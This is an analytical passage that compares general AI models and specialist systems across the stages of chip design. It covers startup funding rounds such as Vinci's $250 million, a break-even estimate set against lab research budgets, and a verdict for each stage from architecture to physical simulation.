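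The chip simulation startup Vinci raised $250 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Engineers usually simulate heat by dividing a chip into small pieces and solving equations for each one. Vinci reports that its model does this up to 1,000 times faster without losing accuracy (Dina, 2026, *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation*). At that speed, a six-hour simulation would take 22 seconds, fast enough for another AI system to use the simulation as a verifier while it learns. Vinci has added a simulation of how chip packages bend when they heat up, but it has only two pilot deployments and hopes to reach 20. It also competes with Synopsys and Cadence, which sell their own AI-based simulation.

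Smaller companies are raising money to design chips with AI agents. Architect Labs raised $24 million to build a system that designs and checks custom chips from start to finish, with the customer supplying only the workload (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*). Agentrys, whose founder previously worked at IBM and Nvidia, raised $24.5 million (Metinko, 2026, *Agentrys raises $24.5M for agentic chip design*).

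These four rounds come to about $600 million, or $200 million a year if the companies spend it over three years. OpenAI's research budget for 2025 was nearly 100 times that yearly figure, so the break-even transfer share is about 1%. General models' transfer share for writing circuits is probably higher, given their success with code. But the calculation leaves out Synopsys and Cadence, which together spend more than $3 billion a year on research and development. Including all of that spending raises the break-even share to about 17%, though most of it goes into conventional software that a general model can use and doesn't have to outperform.

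### Verdict by stage

**Architecture.** No AI system is superhuman at choosing what a chip should contain. General models are more likely than specialist systems to become so first, because the choice depends on predicting what software people will run, and the labs that build them know their own future needs better than a chip-design company does.

General models are ahead at writing circuit code and will probably be the first to become superhuman at it. Specialist training still helps, but developers mostly add it to a general model. This judgement would be wrong if a model trained only on circuits beat the frontier models at designing large blocks with the same tools and compute.

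General models are probably ahead in verification too, though this is less certain. They should become superhuman at finding bugs that break a stated rule sooner than at noticing that the rule itself is wrong. The main measure of progress is the number of bugs that reach manufactured chips.

Specialist software leads in placing and wiring a chip's components. The strongest case for superhuman performance is for the tools that tune this software's settings, because they get better results from the same programs than engineers do by hand. Whether AlphaChip is superhuman is still disputed. A general model would most likely improve this stage by writing a better placement program, and part of the credit for the new layouts would go to that program.

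Specialist systems are first in physical simulation if the measure is speed at equal accuracy, and by Vinci's results, it is much faster than conventional methods. As in weather prediction, the data consists of physical quantities that general models have rarely seen.

General models have a better chance than specialist systems of becoming superhuman at the whole job of designing a chip, since they can operate every tool the work requires. The Jalapeño chip suggests that teams using general models can already finish much sooner. Time and money per working chip are the important measures, and we need results from several more chips, made by several companies, to tell how much of the saving comes from the models.
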